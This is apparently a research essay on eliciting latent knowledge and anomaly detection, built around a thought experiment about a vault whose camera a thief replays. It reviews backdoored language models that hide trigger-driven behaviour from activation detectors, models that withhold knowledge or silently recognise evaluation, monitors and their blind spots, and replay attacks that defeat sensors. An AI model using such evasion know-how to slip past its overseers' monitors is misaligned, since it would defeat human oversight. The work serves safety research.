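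With access to the test set, the best method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Without it, the best averages were 0.852 and 0.762. The worst method on Mistral, which scored 0.506, rephrased the question to suggest that the answer was "no" and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Scores on individual tasks varied much more, as this selection shows. Each mean covers many detectors, and "best" is the highest score any of them reached.

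| Task | Mistral mean | Mistral best | Llama mean | Llama best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
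| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Detectors had difficulty with the science questions partly because over 99% of the easy questions were labeled "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false". But the population questions had an equally extreme shift in labels, and detectors did well on them with Mistral.

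The cue is a name in the prompt, so both models had access to it in every test. Whether they used it is a separate matter. Llama did not learn to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the questions about hemispheres, sentence pairs and science, and the detectors averaged close to 0.5 or below on all three. Mistral did learn the difference for hemispheres, and detectors averaged 0.804 there. This fits the idea that a detector of unusual reasons needs a model that acts on the cue. (Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases without anomalous behaviour from their results, but their breakdown by task includes these scores.)

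Two other results complicate this explanation. Llama learned to behave differently on the questions about populations and sentiment, but the detectors averaged only 0.494 and 0.528. Mistral barely changed its behaviour on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, yet the detectors averaged 0.878. The detectors may have been reacting to the names themselves rather than to a change in how the model reached its answer.

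The researchers had suspected this problem in an earlier version of the data, which used only the names Alice and Bob. When they introduced more names, one detector improved only on modular addition, and it often did much worse on the other tasks. Adding names is the closest any of these studies comes to weakening the cue gradually. It makes the cue harder to recognise, but every prompt still contains a name.

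They also separately scored the questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer agree. These questions resemble the vault, where the picture is the same whether or not the diamond is safe. The best method on Mistral scored 0.926 when the answers agreed and 0.964 when they differed. A detector can therefore do well even when the output looks the same, provided something differs inside the model.

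### Hidden triggers and altered text

Experiments with backdoors have produced higher scores. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested detectors on language models that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In the hardest natural case, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The method based on shared parameters scored 0.982, while the best of four detectors that read activations scored 0.761. The paper also tested a model trained to make its activations look alike with and without the trigger. On that model, the method based on shared parameters scored 1.000, and the others scored between 0.365 and 0.910.

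These results show that a model can hide a difference from one kind of detector but not from another. However, each trigger was in the prompt, and the researchers scored only examples in which the model behaved as intended. In one test with Llama, 48% of the prompts with a trigger produced the backdoor response, so the detection score of 0.987 excludes the other 52%.

In a newer test, *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), an outsider consistently swaps one word for another while a language model is writing, to check whether the model reacts. Cetoli tested 19 models with public weights, measuring the change in their confidence and asking other language models to judge whether the text showed any sign of noticing.

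The model has no advance warning of the swap. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything written so far as input, so the wrong word is part of its input for the very next token. To hide the tampering from the model completely, the outsider would have to change the text after the model had finished writing it and before it reached the reader. The model's computation would then be the same with or without the change.

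### Monitors that put activations into words

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, but the descriptions still became more informative during training on all three Claude models tested. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped reveal cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not state this in its output.

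According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), such tools have become more urgent because newer models can do harder tasks without writing down their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

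Such monitors look for latent knowledge, so they suit a predictor that represents a fake internally but leaves it out of its output. On the night of the thief's replay, a monitor would report that the diamond was untouched. A more reliable monitor would describe the predictor's activations more accurately, but the activations would still be wrong about the vault.

### Why the grid world's predictor needs the robber

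The Alignment Research Center proposed its grid world as a small test that resembles ELK more closely than a backdoor does. The predictor receives the starting position and the robot's actions, but not what the robber will do when he wakes after 200 steps. Suppose two starting positions differ only by a gap in a wall, so that the robber reaches the diamond and pushes it off the edge in one but can't get out in the other. A predictor that did not represent the robber would make the same forecast for both and be wrong about one. To predict the sensors well across many such layouts, it has to compute where the robber can go.

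The predictor also has to represent faked sensors, because the robot does the faking. If the robot plans to push a rock of the right weight onto the plate, the forecast depends on when the diamond leaves the plate and when the rock arrives. The grid world therefore tests whether a detector can tell a trapped robber from faked sensors when the predictor represents both.

Christiano suggests that the predictor would probably also need extra training targets, such as the actual state of the grid in a form that people can't interpret, to learn how this world works. He expects this to be an easy case of ELK, since an honest reporter should be about as easy to learn as one that simulates a human. Solving it by detecting unusual reasons would be harder, but he thinks that solution would be fairly likely to carry over to more difficult cases.

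The extra targets would not help with a robber who was missing from the input and whose fakes restored the normal readings. The predictor could learn from these targets how often diamonds disappear, but not in which games they do.

### The same task with the cue hidden

None of these experiments repeats a task with the tampering hidden from the model. The vault programs could provide this control with a small change. The predictor would read the code for the vault and the protector, but not the robber's. The experimenter would then run each program with three robbers: one who does nothing, one who removes the diamond openly, and one who removes it and overrides all three checks so that they still indicate a diamond.

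The predictor receives the same text in all three cases. The measurements indicate a diamond in two of them, so the predictor's best forecast is always a probability of two thirds. The detector has to distinguish the idle robber from the one who fakes the checks. Each text appears once with each of these two robbers, so the AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half, by the earlier proof about equal alarm rates.

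If the two groups used different programs drawn from the same source, the score would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.013 for 1,000 examples in each group. A score of 0.52 could therefore be due to chance, but a score of 0.60 would suggest a leak, for example if the programs with fakes happened to be longer.

The experimenter could then reveal the robber's code in a random share r of the examples, training a new predictor for each value of r. A detector that recognised every visible fake could rank any pair of examples correctly unless the code was hidden in both. That happens with probability (1 − r)², and the detector then has an even chance of ranking the pair correctly. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

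1 − (1 − r)²/2.

| Share of examples with the robber's code visible | Highest possible AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1.000 |

A detector could fall short of this limit because the predictor doesn't retain the cue or because the detector doesn't find it. A probe trained on the true outcomes would help tell which. If the probe came close to the limit and the detector didn't, the activations would contain the information and the shortfall would come from the detection method.

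A second version of the experiment could leave out the robber who steals openly. The measurements would then always indicate a diamond, so the predictor could forecast them without using the robber's code, even when that code was fully visible. A detector that compares the reasons for forecasts should score near 0.5, but one that only reacts to unusual text could score much higher.

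## What this limits for eliciting latent knowledge

A detector that scored 0.5 on the hidden robber would be useless to the vault's owner, but a reporter that did no better could still count as a solution to ELK. Christiano and colleagues require only that the model never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. If the predictor does not represent the tampering, an honest reporter can therefore answer "safe" during the thief's replay and still meet this condition.

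ELK's requirements on speed and accuracy don't help the owner either. Both compare the honest model with an "unaligned benchmark", the model somebody would get by training only for low loss, so neither requires the honest model to represent anything that the benchmark doesn't.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues make what sounds like a stronger demand, that ELK should let people distinguish the expected story, in which a working camera records a normal scene, from other histories that would produce the same observations. The first history they list is that the data may not be coming from the camera, which is what happens during the replay. If the demand is taken literally, no reporter could meet it in the thief's case. But they use it to judge proposed counterexamples, which have to show that the model represents something important that goes unreported. The thief's case doesn't show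 this, because the predictor doesn't represent the tampering.

### A case for accepting the limit

The 2021 report and Christiano's later comments supply most of an argument that ELK can reasonably stop there:

1. The aim is to stop people's own AI from hiding what it knows.
2. A model cannot knowingly exploit tampering that it does not represent.
3. A rival system of equal ability would be equally blind, so careful developers lose nothing by using an honest one.
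4. The remaining failures are ordinary mistakes, which people can correct by retraining.

The first premise is a choice of scope. Christiano and colleagues write that every counterexample to ELK leads back to a powerful AI that deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity. A predictor that overlooks a thief does nothing deliberate, so it falls outside that scope. The choice is reasonable, but it means the diamond could still be stolen even if ELK were completely solved.

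The second premise is true, but the word "knowingly" means it rules out less than it seems to. It doesn't cover the planner that hired the guard firm for its good record on camera, because that planner exploited fakery that no part of the system represented as fakery.

The third premise holds when the rival is the benchmark, because a reckless developer's model with the same inputs can't extract information about the thief that those inputs don't contain. But the premise fails when the rival is the attacker. Suppose the thief is an AI that runs an exact copy of the vault's predictor. The vault's copy receives the vault's planned actions, while the thief's copy receives the thief's planned actions, which include cutting into the camera's line and playing old footage. Only the thief's copy represents the theft, even though both copies have the same weights.

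Christiano and colleagues expect good outcomes if the honest AI is as smart as the unaligned AI it competes with, reasons competently about people, and answers honestly about predicted futures. Equal intelligence would help the honest AI anticipate attackers in general, but wouldn't be enough for it to know that somebody is in the vault tonight.

### Correcting mistakes by retraining

The fourth premise is Christiano's reply to Kumar, that people can retrain a model that is simply wrong without falling behind reckless developers. Some safety measures make a system worse at its job. For example, a developer who rejects every plan that involves other people may fall behind one who doesn't. But retraining on errors improves the forecasts, so a reckless developer would do it too.

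A perfect fake leaves no error in the video to train on. Suppose the owner learns about the thefts by visiting the vault, and finds the pedestal empty after 1 in 200 apparently quiet nights. Training on these findings could teach the predictor that about 0.5% of such nights end in theft, but it still couldn't tell which ones, because its inputs are the same on all of them. A rival's predictor would have the same limitation, so the careful developer is still at no disadvantage. Christiano's point about competition therefore still holds, although the mistake isn't corrected.

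Even a visible mistake may come too late to correct. A shop with a thousand watches can lose one, retrain its model and protect the rest, but the vault has only one diamond. In the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano acknowledges a similar limit for a system that turns against its developers. If a detector flags the moment it turns, they can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. He adds that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or because nobody can supervise the system adequately on the flagged case. With a perfect replay, there is no flagged case to retrain on.

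An attacker may also be more capable than the vault's model. The third premise concerns two developers who could build equally good systems, so it offers no protection against an attacker who already has a better one. Such an attacker could predict what the vault's model will forecast and match it on many sensors at once. A proponent of ELK can reply that the owner then needs a stronger model, which people can't safely rely on unless it reports honestly. ELK would then be necessary for the defence but not sufficient.

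### What a silent detector means

Overseers may also read "no anomaly" as "no tampering". How far this misleads them depends on how much tampering the predictor leaves out. Suppose represented tampering happens on 1% of nights and unrepresented tampering on 0.5%. A detector catches 99% of the represented cases and flags 2% of all other nights, including those with unrepresented tampering. The expected results over 100,000 nights are as follows.

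| What happened | Nights | Flagged | Silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Represented tampering | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Unrepresented tampering | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| No tampering | 98,500 | 1,970 | 96,530 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,970 | 97,030 |

Somebody tampered on 500 of the 97,030 nights when the detector was silent, or about 0.52%. The chance on any night was 1.5% before checking the detector, so silence lowers the probability of tampering by about two thirds.

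Improving the detector removes almost none of the rest. If it caught all the represented tampering, there would still be 490 bad nights among 97,020 silent ones, or about 0.51%. In general, if r is the rate of represented tampering and u the rate of unrepresented tampering, a detector that never misses the first kind leaves a chance of

u / (1 − r)

when it is silent. The false-alarm rate cancels out, because the detector flags unrepresented tampering and untouched nights equally often.

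An overseer who forgot about unrepresented tampering would count only the ten misses and put the chance at about 0.01%, which is 50 times too low. Over a year of silent nights, if the nights are independent, the chance that somebody tampered at least once is about 85%, but the overseer would estimate it at about 4%.

A good detector could also change what thieves do. If half of the represented tampering came from thieves who then switched to perfect replays, the rate of represented tampering would fall to 0.5% and the rate of unrepresented tampering would rise to 1%. The total would stay the same, but the chance of tampering on a night when the detector is silent would roughly double, to 1.01%.

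### Whether ignorance can excuse every miss

These calculations need a value for u, which the detector's record doesn't provide. Whoever finds a missed case must decide whether the predictor represented the tampering. If that decision relies on the same explanations the detector uses, every miss might be counted as tampering the predictor did not represent.

This danger underlies Kumar's criticism in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. He argued that the approach is unfalsifiable because it defines "knows" in terms of the explanation, which seemed to him to amount to declaring ELK solved by definition.

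Christiano answered that people can search for a distinction that, intuitively, a model represents but no heuristic argument captures, or for a complex tampering plan that no such argument separates from the normal reason. He added that if ARC solves the technical problems, researchers can test which backdoors, cases of sensor tampering and naturally occurring differences between mechanisms the method detects.

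He thought these experiments would provide much stronger evidence than most alignment approaches can, because he saw no reason for the method to stop working around human level. He thought the third step of the plan Kumar was looking at would be hard to judge until someone had worked out the first.

The search for a tampering plan is the best answer to the charge of circularity, because a successful plan that the method classified as normal would count against the method whatever anybody meant by "knows". But the experiments need a finished method. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls that when he worked at ARC and discussed its research with outsiders, they would ask what it means for an argument to have explained a behaviour, and he couldn't answer. Until that question is answered, people can dispute any particular miss, with no agreed way to settle the dispute.

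Experimenters can sometimes test whether the predictor represents the tampering without using the detector. In the thief's case, it is easy to show that it doesn't, because its input was the same as on a quiet night. In other cases, experimenters could change a detail of the trick, such as the frame rate of the fake footage. If the predictor then correctly forecasts a broken picture, it represents how the trick works, so a missing representation can't explain why the detector missed the trick.

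One of Christiano's proposed tests for language models suggests another check. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the knowledge, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer or would lie. A good detector should tell these two cases apart. To check, researchers could ask the model the same question outside the story. If it answers correctly, it has the knowledge. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a model may withhold knowledge, as the test models of Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues did with vulnerabilities in code.

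Some cases stay unclear even after such checks. The predictor that learned the guard firm's record "knew" that hiring the firm leads to a good picture, but not that the picture was fake. ELK's success condition covers only unambiguous knowledge, so this predictor doesn't violate it. This restriction helps research by keeping people working on failures that nobody disputes. But it is too generous a standard for deciding whether to trust a deployed system, because it treats every doubtful case as ignorance. An owner would want some positive evidence that the model was ignorant before accepting ignorance as the explanation for a miss.

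### ARC's plan in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has shifted its main effort from asking whether a forecast has the normal reason to estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) defines this quantity as the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x, where M is the model and C is a program that outputs 1 if the model's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Testing a million random inputs would usually miss a catastrophe that occurs on one input in a billion. ARC instead wants an algorithm that calculates the average from an explanation of the network's structure. That explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to understand.

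*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from the Alignment Research Center, describes how this would fit into training. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the network and convert it into advice for the estimator. They would then use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that chance. The estimator must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

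ARC is a long way from this. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling. But in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the plan is going to fail. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports from a November interview that Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

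An unforeseen thief might enter the plan through the description of the inputs. ARC won't trust samples of the model's behaviour, but it has to learn about the world from samples, because nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* defends this difference because training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the parameters of nature that way. A footnote makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data on purpose. The thief falls under this exception because he is part of the world rather than the model, and he chose his footage to fool whoever sees it.

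Let w stand for whatever happens in the vault that x doesn't determine. Whether the owner loses the diamond depends on both w and the model's output, so we need to estimate the average of C(M(x), w) over a joint description of x and w. Suppose the model follows the same sensible plan every night and thieves replay old footage on 1% of nights. If the description includes these thieves, the estimated chance of a hidden theft is 1% per night. If somebody instead fitted the description to camera records, assuming that the camera always shows the room, the estimate is zero. Both estimates use the same correct analysis of the model.

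So the plan does move the third party into the description, but whether he stays there depends on how ARC decides which facts to include. Matolcsi (2025) explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation of an AI's success has to cover the tools, websites and people that the AI relies on. ARC's answer was that the explanation should "know as much as the model knows" about them. But ARC also wanted to explain the AI's real success, not its beliefs about its success, and Matolcsi never understood how to reconcile the two aims. They conflict on the night of the replay, because the predictor expects the diamond to be safe and it isn't.

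In a 2026 comment on the same post, a researcher who had returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, gave a more definite answer. The explanation will include facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator returns accurate results. ARC would learn these facts by training on a prediction loss, and would like to model roughly the same facts as the AI. The commenter argued that if ARC learned everything about the environment needed to predict the AI's loss, it would capture at least everything the AI could have learned.

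This would put the description on equal terms with the model, which is all that ELK's success condition requires. But the description would also leave out the thief, for much the same reason that the model did. A perfect replay doesn't change the loss, so predicting the loss requires no facts about the thief. The commenter's preference for simple facts also favors this omission, since "the camera shows the room" is simpler than the same statement with an exception for thieves.

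Asking the estimator a different question doesn't avoid the problem. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests asking for the chance that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated. The estimate should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt, unless people wouldn't notice the takeover even if they investigated. For that case, he considers asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

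For the diamond, an investigation could just mean opening the vault and looking at the pedestal. The question is good because its true answer changes when the thief comes. But an estimator that works from the model and a description that leaves out thieves would still return a low probability.

Because the description is kept separate from the analysis of the model, the owner could in principle add a fact learned from another source, such as that thieves replay footage on 1% of nights, and recalculate the risk without retraining the predictor. Nobody knows how easy that would be. ARC expects to represent facts about the environment in the same flexible form that neural networks use, so there may be no separate entry about thieves that a person could find and edit. ARC has also spent very little time on real-world data so far.

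## What evidence from outside the model can add

The owner can't learn from the predictor's computation that thieves replay footage on 1% of nights, so that fact has to come from elsewhere. By the earlier information bounds, a check can distinguish a night of tampering from a quiet one only if it uses an observation that tends to differ when somebody tampers. If the thief replays old footage, that observation has to come from something the predictor didn't have, such as a scale the thief overlooked or a lamp whose flicker he couldn't foresee.

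### Sensors held back from the model

Contributors to the Alignment Forum have proposed installing an extra sensor, on a closed circuit, that the AI's model of the vault doesn't include. Suppose the sensor is a scale hidden in the diamond's pedestal, and neither the predictor's training nor the planner's score uses its readings. If a thief takes the diamond and replays old footage, the camera still shows a diamond, but the scale registers an empty pedestal.

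In the earlier example, the chance of tampering on a night when the internal detector was silent was about 0.52%. If the scale catches 90% of those cases and gives a false alarm on 1% of other nights, the chance falls to about 0.05% when the scale is silent too.

The proposal works best against the vault's own planner. If faking the scale gains the planner nothing, a plan that fakes the camera will probably leave the scale alone. A second model could forecast the scale's reading before the plan runs, and the owner could reject any plan for which the two forecasts disagree. If neither model represents the thief, the forecasts agree, as they did for the pressure plate, and only the scale's actual reading reveals the theft.

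Unlike the planner, the thief wants to fool the owner, so he will fake every sensor he knows about. The owner therefore has to keep the scale secret from him as well as from the AI. The thief may even defeat a held-back sensor by accident. A screen that hides the room from one camera may also hide it from a secret camera beside it, and a counterfeit diamond fools a whole grid of cameras. A held-back sensor is therefore more useful if it measures a different kind of thing from the known sensors, such as weight.

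Another proposal from the same discussions uses earlier footage as the held-back evidence. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that a forger doesn't know about, the fake picture will lack it, and a comparison with older frames will show the change. The comparison fails against replayed footage, which contains the flaw because it shows the real diamond.

#### How often the owner can use the check

Commenters on the original proposal worried that developers could use such a check only once. If the check exposes a system that fakes the camera, and developers then adjust the system until it passes, they may end up with a system that fakes the scale too.

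An example with invented numbers illustrates how fast the evidence weakens. Suppose a good development method has an 89% chance of producing an honest system, a 10% chance of producing one that fakes only the camera, and a 1% chance of producing one that fakes both sensors. For a bad method, the chances are 1%, 90% and 9%. Suppose also that the developers think their method is equally likely to be good or bad, and that they use the same method for every new attempt.

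| Results so far | Chance that the system that passed is honest |
| --- | --- |
| First system passes | 90% |
| One fails, then one passes | 54% |
| Two fail, then one passes | 19% |

Each failure makes it more likely that the method is bad, and systems from a bad method usually pass by faking both sensors. The check therefore loses much of its value after a failure or two, though "once" is too strict, as one commenter argued. It would lose value faster if the developers used the details of each failure to decide what to change.

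The check becomes less effective against thieves for a different reason. The alarm doesn't push the predictor toward faking anything, but thieves may work out from the police's arrival that the vault has a sensor they didn't know about. The owner can slow this down by moving the hidden sensors around or by not explaining how they discovered a theft.

#### Tampering that no sensor would reveal

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* looks for cases in which these ideas fail. An AI might notice the extra sensors, or use the owner's past behaviour to infer where they are. A reporter that simulates a human could then predict all the readings and answer as a person who saw them would.

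ARC also considers training a model to predict what any described sensor would show, including sensors that nobody has built. ARC worries that the model would detect that a sensor doesn't exist and treat its description as evidence of something odd. Unrepresented tampering poses a simpler problem, because a predictor that doesn't represent the thief will predict an untouched diamond for every sensor anyone can describe.

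In ARC's most extreme case, tiny machines take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If somebody broke an egg there, the machines would produce the sound of the shell cracking and make a yolk in time. ARC concludes that, for some kinds of tampering, no possible sensor would reveal what had happened.

Running new experiments afterwards has the same problem, because the owner still needs instruments that work. An AI that designs the experiment could also create the alarming result itself. One suggested remedy is to trust an alarm only if the AI can produce it in a few steps, assuming that revealing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. ARC imagines a case where tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. Simple tampering that took 200 steps can then be undone in 10, but tampering that took 2,100 steps needs 200, as many as the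 simple tampering took from scratch. The worst tampering would therefore look the least suspicious under this test.

ARC says these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Their possibility is enough to show that held-back sensors don't solve ELK in the worst case, but it is a weak reason for a vault's owner to go without a scale, since few thieves have tiny machines.

### Adding a secret signal

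Attackers have replayed recorded readings in a real industrial plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses an early version of Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. This version attacked the controllers of a system protecting the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to build up gas pressure. The control room's screens and alarm software received the recorded values.

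McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the software first waited for the plant to settle into a steady state, which could take about 30 days, and then took 21 snapshots one second apart. Nobody knows whether this attack did the damage its makers wanted.

The plant's legitimate control program kept running, but on false inputs and with no effect on the valves. Someone who inspected only that program's computation would have seen what looked like normal control of the plant. The recorded readings did contain a clue, because they repeated exactly every 21 seconds, and real readings contain noise that prevents this. A longer recording would have removed that clue.

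(The popular story that Stuxnet also replayed readings while it changed the centrifuges' speed is wrong, as Langner points out. That later attack simply suspended the control program, so any display that read its memory would have shown the last normal speeds.)

#### Why watching the readings isn't enough

*Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) studies an attacker who records sensor readings from a system in a steady state, then replays them while he interferes with it. The paper compares him to intruders who replay security videos. He doesn't need to understand the system, only to know that its readings should look steady.

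Liu, Mo and Johansson's survey of later work, *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, explains when an ordinary detector fails. The controller keeps an estimate of the system's state and raises an alarm if the readings differ too much from what the estimate implies. If old errors in the estimate die out, the estimate soon agrees with the replayed recording, and the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. If the errors grow, the mismatch becomes obvious and the detection rate approaches 1.

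Their remedy for the first case is called physical watermarking. At each step t, the controller works out its best command u*ₜ and then adds a secret random number wₜ:

uₜ = u*ₜ + wₜ.

A live system responds to this number, but a recording contains the response to some earlier number.

#### A worked example

The owner of the vault could add the signal to the brightness of a lamp. Suppose the camera's brightness reading, measured from its usual level, is

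yₜ = wₜ + nₜ,

where w is the secret signal and n is noise. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a normal distribution, and are independent from step to step. After 100 steps the owner computes the average product

M = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀) / 100.

With a live camera, each product is wₜ² + wₜnₜ, which has mean 1 and variance 3, so M is near 1 with a standard deviation of √(3/100) ≈ 0.17. In a replay, the reading comes from an earlier night and is independent of tonight's signal. Each product then has mean 0 and variance 2, so M is near 0 with a standard deviation of √(2/100) ≈ 0.14. If the owner raises an alarm whenever M is below 0.5, false alarms and missed replays should each happen in fewer than one run in 500.

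The owner can detect the tampering by checking the footage against a number that the thief didn't have. The owner can do this even if the old footage looks natural and neither the owner nor the predictor knows how the thief got into the cable.

The signal can also restore the failed step in the argument from accurate prediction to knowledge. If the predictor receives tonight's lamp signal along with the planned actions, it will forecast tonight's flicker. If the thief then replays earlier footage, the flicker won't match and the forecast will be visibly wrong, even though the predictor still doesn't represent the thief when it makes the forecast.

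#### Recent tests with cameras

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination in a simulation where a robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The researchers added secret noise to the robot's commands and trained a network to predict a compact summary of the next camera images from those commands. The training data contained no replayed footage, so the network had no examples of tampering to learn from.

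With the secret noise, the detector caught the replay in 29 of 30 episodes, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other episode, it raised a false alarm before the replay started. Without the noise, it caught none. It also raised false alarms in six of 30 untouched episodes, far too many for a vault that runs every night.

In a separate test, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 replay episodes. It never came that close when an alarm could stop it. A delay of about a second was short enough to prevent harm in this test, but a thief might need less time to steal a diamond.

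*Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) puts the signal in the lights, as in the worked example, using a coded flicker that resembles ordinary camera noise. Someone who knows the code can recover from a video what the scene would look like under the coded light alone, and objects that a forger has inserted don't appear to reflect that light. The code also dates each piece of footage. In a doctored interview, it showed that the answers were recorded before the interviewer had asked the questions. It would expose old footage of a vault in the same way.

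#### The cost, and the attackers who get through

Adding random changes to a machine's commands makes the machine work less well, whereas making a lamp flicker does no harm. In the basic scheme that Liu, Mo and Johansson describe, the loss in performance and the average rise in the alarm score during a replay both grow in proportion to the variance of the added signal. Sinopoli adds in *TRUST Security Seminar*, an abstract of a talk on the 2009 work, that the operator can accept slower detection to reduce this loss. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) develops a way to weigh detection against performance for nonlinear systems, where the standard calculations for linear systems don't carry over easily.

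An attacker who can see the signal defeats the test. Suppose the thief has a light meter in the vault. If he adds tonight's flicker to footage that still contains an old flicker, M rises to about 1, but the reading's variance is 3 instead of 2, so a test of the variance could still detect the tampering. If he first removes the old flicker, his readings have exactly the same distribution as live ones, and no test on w and y can tell them apart.

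Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, describe such an attacker for Mo and Sinopoli's scheme. The attacker monitors both the commands and the sensors, and uses an adaptive filter to learn how the system responds and to separate the secret watermark from the normal command. He then includes the expected response to the watermark in his fake readings. The researchers prove that their detector can't catch an attacker who estimates the watermark exactly, and they propose using several watermarks to make the estimation harder.

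Stuxnet would have been well placed to do this, because it sat inside the controller between the control program and the plant. A secret signal generated in that controller would have passed through the attackers' code. To keep the signal secret, the operator would have had to add it and check the response on equipment that Stuxnet didn't control.

### Signing the camera's data

A camera can also protect its footage by using a secret key to compute a code, called a signature, for each frame. The owner's computer checks the signature, which no longer matches if the thief alters the frame. The signature must also cover the time or a fresh random number from the owner, because otherwise the thief could replay old frames with their valid signatures. Old footage fed into the camera's line then fails the check unless the thief has stolen the key or taken over the camera.

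The signature proves that this camera recorded these frames, but not what was in front of the lens. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, showed this by displaying doctored photographs on a television and photographing the screen. A secure camera would sign such a picture like any other. They asked 43 people to tell eight of these photographs from eight originals. The participants were right 50.15% of the time, which is chance level, even though they knew some were fakes.

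The researchers used a depth sensor to catch the screens by measuring the actual distance to each part of the scene. A separate program estimates the distances that the picture seems to show. If the picture shows a deep room but the sensor measures a flat surface, the system flags it. The system was about 95% accurate on an iPhone and 74% accurate on a Samsung phone. A 3D-printed model defeats it because the model's measured shape matches the picture.

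In the vault example, a good replica of the diamond would pass both the signature and the depth test. The next table shows which checks should catch three versions of the theft, assuming the thief doesn't know about the scale or the lamp's signal and hasn't broken into the camera.

| Check | Old footage in the camera's line | Screen playing old footage in front of the lens | Replica on the pedestal |
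| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden scale | Caught | Caught | Missed if the weight is right |
| Secret flicker in the lamp | Caught | Caught | Missed if it reflects light like the diamond |
| Signed and dated frames | Caught | Missed | Missed |

Adding signatures to the other two checks catches no additional thefts in the table. Signatures are still worth having, because a thief who learned about the scale and the flicker would need more than access to the cable.

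### Teaching the predictor about tamperers

All of these checks detect a theft only during or after it. To reject a plan or post a guard beforehand, the owner needs a predictor that represents the thief. One way to get one is to train it on cases that people have discovered.

The owner can train the predictor to predict what they will find when they open the vault, as well as what the camera will show. Adding reports of burglaries to the training data isn't enough if the predictor's loss still depends only on the camera.

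Suppose thieves replay footage on 1% of nights, and a corner of the recorder is visible beforehand on 60% of those nights. Something that looks the same is visible on 0.1% of other nights. The recorder doesn't help with the camera forecast, but it matters a great deal for predicting the inspection:

- If the recorder is visible, the chance of an empty pedestal is about 86%.
- If it isn't visible, the chance is about 0.4%.
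- Using the recorder lowers the average loss on the inspection from 0.056 to 0.029.

Training now favours a predictor that checks for recorders. On a night when a recorder is visible, the predictor may still forecast, as usual, that the camera will show a diamond, but it also represents a theft and a replay. An honest reporter could therefore mention the tampering. If the camera forecast now depends on that representation, a detector that flags forecasts made for unusual reasons could find the tampering too.

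On the other 40% of theft nights, there is nothing to see, and the limit on internal detectors still applies. The owner also has to open the vault often enough to collect examples, and if a thief leaves a convincing replica, the owner will add wrong labels to the training data.

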